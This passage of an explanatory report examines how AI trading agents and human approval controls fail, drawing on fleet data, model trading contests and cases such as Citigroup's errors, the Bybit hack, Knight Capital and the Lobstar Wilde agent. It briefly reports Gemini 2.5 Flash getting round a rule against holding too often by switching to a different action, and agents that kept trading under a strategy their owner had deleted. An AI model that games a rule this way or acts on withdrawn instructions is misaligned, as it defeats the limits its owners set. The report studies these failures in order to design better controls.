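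Leverage depended heavily on which agent was trading and on the risk slider, where each of the five levels added about 0.4 to the multiple. If an owner's written instructions specified a leverage figure, the agent generally followed it. But agents did not adjust their leverage to the market. Across their 6,400 closed positions, they used about the same leverage in the calmest sixth as in the most volatile sixth.

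| Market when the agent opened the position | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5× | 0.7% | −0.1% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5× | 4.3% | −1.0% |

*Figures from Barton and colleagues, rounded.*

If moves grow with the square root of time, the typical daily move was about 1.5% in the calmest markets and 8.6% in the most volatile. A 20% loss was 13 typical daily moves away in the calmest markets and 2.3 in the most volatile. To keep the same safety margin in the most volatile markets, the agents would have needed to cut their leverage from 5 to about 0.9, which means not borrowing at all. They also tended to take larger positions in more volatile markets.

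The company tried to fix this by instructing the model to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, but they still chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often than the others (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to state the distance when they were trading aggressively, so stating it probably did not cause the extra liquidations. The researchers recommend having code reduce the leverage of each order as the market becomes more volatile.

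This is a reason for customers who confirm an agent's orders to be wary of a well-written risk warning in a proposal. The agent may describe the danger accurately and still propose the order it would have proposed anyway.

Barton and colleagues calculated that automatic exits would have worked better. If code had closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly because fewer positions would have ended in liquidation. The fleet would still have lost money. In live operation, some positions also lacked this protection. Over one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective order because the software had reached a limit on how many it could create. A broker can prevent this by accepting a purchase and its protective order only as a pair.

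Agents in the two fleets also handled conflicts between sliders and written instructions differently. In the vaults, the activity slider generally prevailed, though agents at the lowest setting traded somewhat more if their owners wrote insistent instructions. In the later fleet, written instructions often overrode the slider, and agents traded far more than the setting called for. An owner can't tell which will happen by looking at the slider, so a broker should make clear whether a setting is a hard limit or just advice to the model.

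Even deleting an instruction did not always stop an agent from following it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the old text three weeks later because it had kept a copy in its memory. Under strategy-level approval, when a customer withdraws a plan, the software therefore needs to clear it from the agent's memory too, or block orders that don't belong to a current plan.

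The software around the model also influenced which assets the agents chose. Their screen listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded contracts. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Barton and colleagues treat this as their one clear causal result, because the contracts on either side of the cutoff were in similar market conditions. A broker could therefore steer customers' agents toward certain stocks just by choosing which ones its data tools return first.

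### How the fleet compared with human traders

Over four days in August, the second fleet made money on 41% of its round trips (positions opened and then closed). A sample of retail traders on the same exchange, with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000, made money on 50% of theirs. Both groups typically held positions for about two hours.

The gap is uncertain. The fleet's figure comes from 353 round trips, which would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the trades were independent. But positions opened on the same day rise and fall together, and Barton and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes such margins about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the fleet's true rate could be from about 28% to 54%, which includes the traders' 50%. The fleet's losses are more certain. Between June 8 and July 26, the agents lost $217,000 in total, mostly in simulated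 money, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees.

Real trading would probably have gone worse. The simulation filled every order at the current price, left out the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other, and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would.

DXRG built both systems and promotes the idea that the software around a model matters more than the model, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But it also published unflattering results and withdrew three earlier claims, including two about groups of agents that had seemed to make money. Its evidence on sizing and leverage is the strongest part of the record, because it comes from thousands of positions and does not depend on whether the agents were lucky.

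Some other findings are only associations. Vault owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to beat the market. The concrete instructions may have helped, or the people who wrote them may have known more about trading.

### Contests between models

Several companies have given models real money to trade and published the results. In the best-known trial, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency futures for just over two weeks without human intervention. *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, from the news site ForkLog, lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four models lost money. Published figures for their losses differ, but GPT-5 did worst in every account, losing about 60%.

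The testing before the contest, which Nof1 describes in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, is more useful for judging controls. The first prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and told the models so, but several models read them in the opposite order, which would make a rising price look like a falling one. Listing the oldest price first fixed the problem.

Nof1 also tried a rule that barred models from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then used a different action, for updating its trading plan, and went back to holding, which followed the rule as written but defeated its purpose. Similarly, if a customer limits the number of purchases per day, an agent could make each purchase larger.

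Later that year, Nof1 ran four contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks. They traded tokens that track share prices, not the shares themselves, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of both seasons. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). With the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that "giving an LLM money right now and just having it go" was not yet workable. His company is developing a system for building trading agents, which gives him a reason to argue that models need more than a prompt.

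Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Prediction Arena*. Six models each started with $10,000 and traded for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. All six lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, a similar exchange where the models could search for their own markets, they lost an average of 1.1% over four weeks, although one of the six never traded. The choice of market can therefore affect returns more than the choice of model.

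Code in *Prediction Arena* stopped each model from borrowing or putting more than 15% of its account into one market. These limits worked as written, but they did not cap the total placed on related bets. On February 11, Grok's account fell 9% in about five hours when several bets that depended on similar events lost together. A retail customer faces the same risk if an agent with a 15% cap per stock buys six chipmakers.

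In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the coded limits were the only risk controls that held in *Prediction Arena*, and that the models often ignored risk advice in their prompts. Their own agent, Raven-Agent, adds a cap on all bets tied to one event and stops opening positions after a large loss. It had made $53.92 from 20 predictions on a live Polymarket account, far too few to tell skill from luck.

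Raven-Agent's designers also replayed its past forecasts under different trading rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked favorable lost 10.7%, while the full system of filters and bet sizes gained 15.9%. Both used the same forecasts, so the difference came from the code that decided which ones to act on and how much to bet. But the gain comes from 42 trades, some of which were still open when the designers calculated it.

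*Prediction Arena* also shows why simulated trading results can look too good. Its live models often failed to trade because nobody was offering the contract at their price, while the software filled every order from models trading with simulated money. Heavily traded stocks are much easier to buy, but the same caution applies to a customer whose agent does well in simulated trading of a small company's shares.

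### Why the records do not settle which arrangement is safer

None of these projects compared similar orders with and without approval. DXRG's agents and the contest models traded without approval, so their losses can't show whether approvers would have prevented any. Many of the losing trades were permitted and properly formed, so an approver would have had to judge the market better than the agent did to reject them.

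AllPath changed its approval policy, but other things changed too. On the paper account, the agent proposed about two and a half changes a week while Zhang was approving them and about six a week afterward. Chip stocks rose in August, and the market was different in September. A safeguard meant to restore approval after a large loss was never triggered, so the study can't show whether it would have worked.

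A fair comparison would randomly assign orders to go out with or without approval. In the earlier example, a gate cut the share of wrong orders from 0.5% to 0.1%. A study would need about 3,000 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One customer placing 20 orders a day would take more than a year to place all 6,000, while a large broker could do it in a day with volunteers. The broker would also have to record what each customer wanted before the agent acted, because otherwise nobody could tell which orders were wrong.

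## Case reports of approvals and code that failed

When a trading or payment error costs tens of millions of dollars, regulators and courts often reconstruct it minute by minute, including what the approver saw on the screen. Most of the best-documented cases involve banks and trading firms, not AI agents, but these firms relied on the same kinds of checks a retail customer can use, such as a confirmation box, a second reader, a hard limit or a review of new code.

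### A $58 million order that became $444 billion

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for the total value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The agent in the Ford example makes the same error when it orders 200 shares instead of $200 worth. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records what the trader saw.

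The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down, so the field the trader looked at multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. It showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Next, a box listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the size of the whole basket gave no figure, because the software lacked the market data to calculate one. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

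Hard limits had reduced the total to $196 billion by blocking any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most passed.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
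| Suspended by other controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader canceled | 42 | $25 billion |

*Figures from the FCA, rounded.*

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order, about 14 minutes after sending it. The total would have been far higher if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. One index of European shares fell by more than 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and two UK regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

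The trader found the mistake on a separate screen, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares. The staff who usually monitored such orders were on leave, and the team covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. That team was calling other trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader canceled the order.

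The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The New York limit was $4 billion, or 69 times the intended sale, so it would have stopped this order but not one that was ten times too large. The default caps at Webull and tastytrade have the same weakness.

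Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. A customer who raises a cap for one large purchase could similarly forget to lower it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), traders could easily click through the warnings, and the firm tested each system separately but not how an order passed through all of them.

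The trader's behavior fits the experiments on repeated warnings, but inattention was only part of the problem. The software displayed a meaningless total when it had no price, and that total matched the number the trader was looking for. Reading the order on the broker's own screen is good advice only if that screen leaves the total blank or blocks the order when data is missing.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

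On August 11, 2020, Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). It also sent them $894 million, the whole amount Revlon still owed them, three years before it was due. Three people had reviewed and approved the transaction, the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022) notes in its account of the court case.

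Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 trial opinion explains how all three missed the error. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields, labeled "front", "fund" and "principal". The employee who entered the transaction filled in only "principal", and the two people who checked it also believed this was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. Everyone expected the interest to leave, so the warning looked normal.

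The second and third approvals added almost nothing because all three people held the same false belief about how the software worked. The bank's manual listed all three fields, but an on-screen warning that $894 million was about to leave the bank would have been a better check. A hard limit could also have blocked any payment larger than the interest due.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. In September 2022, an appeals court reversed that decision, finding that a reasonably prudent person would have investigated whether such an unexpected payment was a mistake. Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December, according to a case summary in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

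A retail investor would have a much weaker claim. The lenders had received money that nobody owed them yet, but someone who sells shares to a mistaken buyer gives up something of equal value and has no reason to suspect that an order for 200 shares of Ford was a mistake.

### Fifteen zeros

In April 2024, Citigroup employees meant to credit $280 to a customer's account but credited $81 trillion. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, report that the payments had become stuck after a check for possible sanctions violations. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't.

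A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error and approved the transaction for processing the next day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

A field that started out empty would have prevented the mistake, and almost any upper limit would have blocked it, since the amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value of about $150 billion. Citigroup told Lake that it could not have made a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. That may well be true, but the error didn't test those controls because the transfer was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts.

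The employee who caught the error was looking at balances rather than the payment instruction. The bank could still reverse the entry because it controlled both accounts, but an evening check of a brokerage account can't undo a filled order.

### A correct address on the wrong transaction

On February 21, 2025, employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit meant to approve a routine transfer from a cold wallet, a store of cryptocurrency kept offline for safety. The wallet required several people to sign each transaction. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said every signer saw a screen with the correct address.

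The signers had in fact approved a change to the program that controlled the wallet. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Bybit's explanation that this change gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took about 400,000 ether, and Bybit could not simply reverse the transfers the way Citigroup had reversed its credit.

A more careful trader at Citigroup in London could have noticed the $196 billion in the final box, but Bybit's signers had no such clue on their screens. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* also describes the screen as showing what looked like a legitimate transaction to the intended destination. Requiring more signatures would not have helped if each new signer had relied on the same display.

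Signers could have caught the substitution on a separate device, running different software, that showed in plain words what each signature would authorize. A message such as "replace the program that controls this wallet" would not have looked like a routine transfer. A spending cap inside the wallet's program would not have been enough, because the thieves gained control by changing that program. The wallet would have needed a rule that its program could be changed only through a separate procedure. NinjaTrader's `update_risk_settings` command raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

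This case is also a reason to confirm orders in the broker's app rather than in the customer's AI application, which could show one order and send another. Even then, the customer has to trust the broker's software and their own phone.

### Old code on one of Knight Capital's servers

The trading firm Knight Capital wrote code so that its customers could take part in a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1, 2012. The code was for Knight's order router, which splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

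The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. To activate the new code, Knight reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers, so the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. As a result, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, up from the $440 million it first announced.

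Knight missed several chances to prevent this. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Earlier stages of Knight's software checked incoming customer orders, but no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

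The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that did not show the limit. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate they grew, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, so a working limit could have prevented nearly all the loss.

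Knight first tried a common fix, going back to an earlier version of its code, but the earlier version was the faulty one. When staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, Power Peg started on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A customer whose script misbehaves should stop it and cancel its open orders before trying to fix it.

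The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A review of the new code alone would probably have found nothing, because the seven servers that received it processed their orders correctly. For a generated script, the equivalent check is to compare the hash of every running copy with the hash of the latest approved version. Matching an earlier approved version isn't enough, because Power Peg had once been approved too. This matters to anyone who runs a script on a rented server and forgets that an old copy is still running at home.

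Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when its software used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems had enough protection against mistaken orders.

### An agent that mistook its balance for a purchase

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account, and it could send money without anyone's approval. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it $50,000 in February 2026 and told it to turn that into $1 million, according to ForkLog. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money online.

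One user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and then sent the user everything it held, around 52.4 million tokens. At the market price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens.

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (writing as pashpashpash), traces the mistake to a crash. The agent's software had produced a tool name longer than the AI provider's limit of 200 characters, and the provider rejected every later request in that session. Pash had to start a new session, without the agent's working memory. He told the agent to read its old conversations, and it learned about its habit of giving away tokens but not about the millions it already owned. After buying the $300 worth of tokens, it checked its balance, saw 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all.

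Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to about $450,000 (Pash). Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788, and the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. Selling them all at once would probably have lowered the price, so the higher estimates may overstate what the agent could have got for them.

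Whale Alert also repeats a theory that the agent misplaced a decimal point. Pash's account is more convincing because he had access to the agent's records, and it explains why the agent sent exactly what it held. But the crash was only part of the cause, because anyone can send tokens to a public wallet. Even an agent with a perfect memory could mistake its balance for its latest purchase if a gift arrived at the wrong moment.

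A $500 cap on each transfer would have blocked the payment. Ordinary code could also have read the number of tokens from the purchase record, instead of relying on the model to work it out. A confirmation gate would probably have worked too, if the screen showed the value in dollars. An approver who saw only "52,400,000 LOBSTAR" might not have known whether that was a lot.

The case also shows a limit of separate accounts. Pash put in $50,000, but the agent could give away far more because strangers had added to the wallet. He still came out ahead because the publicity increased trading in the token, which earned the wallet fees. By the end of the day, the wallet held more than $300,000.

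A brokerage agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose a customer already owns 500 shares of Ford, the agent buys another 16, and the customer tells it to sell "the shares you just bought". If the agent looks only at the account's balance, it could sell all 516. A rule against selling more shares than the account holds wouldn't prevent this. Interactive Brokers' partition reduces the risk, because customers can't move existing holdings into it.

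### Which failures become public

Citigroup told two US regulators about the $81 trillion credit, but the public learned of it only when the Financial Times saw an internal account ten months later. Banks do not have to report such near misses to regulators, so no comprehensive public data exists, as Gandel and Franklin point out. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report.

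By contrast, *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (Dickinson Law, 2022) reports that a lawyer who worked on a brief for the Revlon appeal found only five mistaken wire transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that had become public since 2014. Citigroup alone had more than four times as many near misses in two years. The two counts measure different things, however, because a near miss is a mistake the bank manages to reverse.

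One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen and to justify a simple fix, such as showing the total value before the final click. Estimating how often approvals fail would also require knowing how many orders approvers handled correctly, including those with mistakes they caught. If the London trader had noticed the $196 billion and clicked "Cancel", the FCA would have had no trading loss to investigate. So the fact that four of these cases involved people who approved something, and only one involved an agent acting alone, doesn't mean that approvals are worse than no approvals.

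Small losses are even less likely to become public. A customer who ends up with too much Ford stock might lose very little, or make money and never complain. Even the person who approved an order would miss some errors. A customer who approved the oil-fund order from Inskip's test and lost money could easily have blamed the price of oil.
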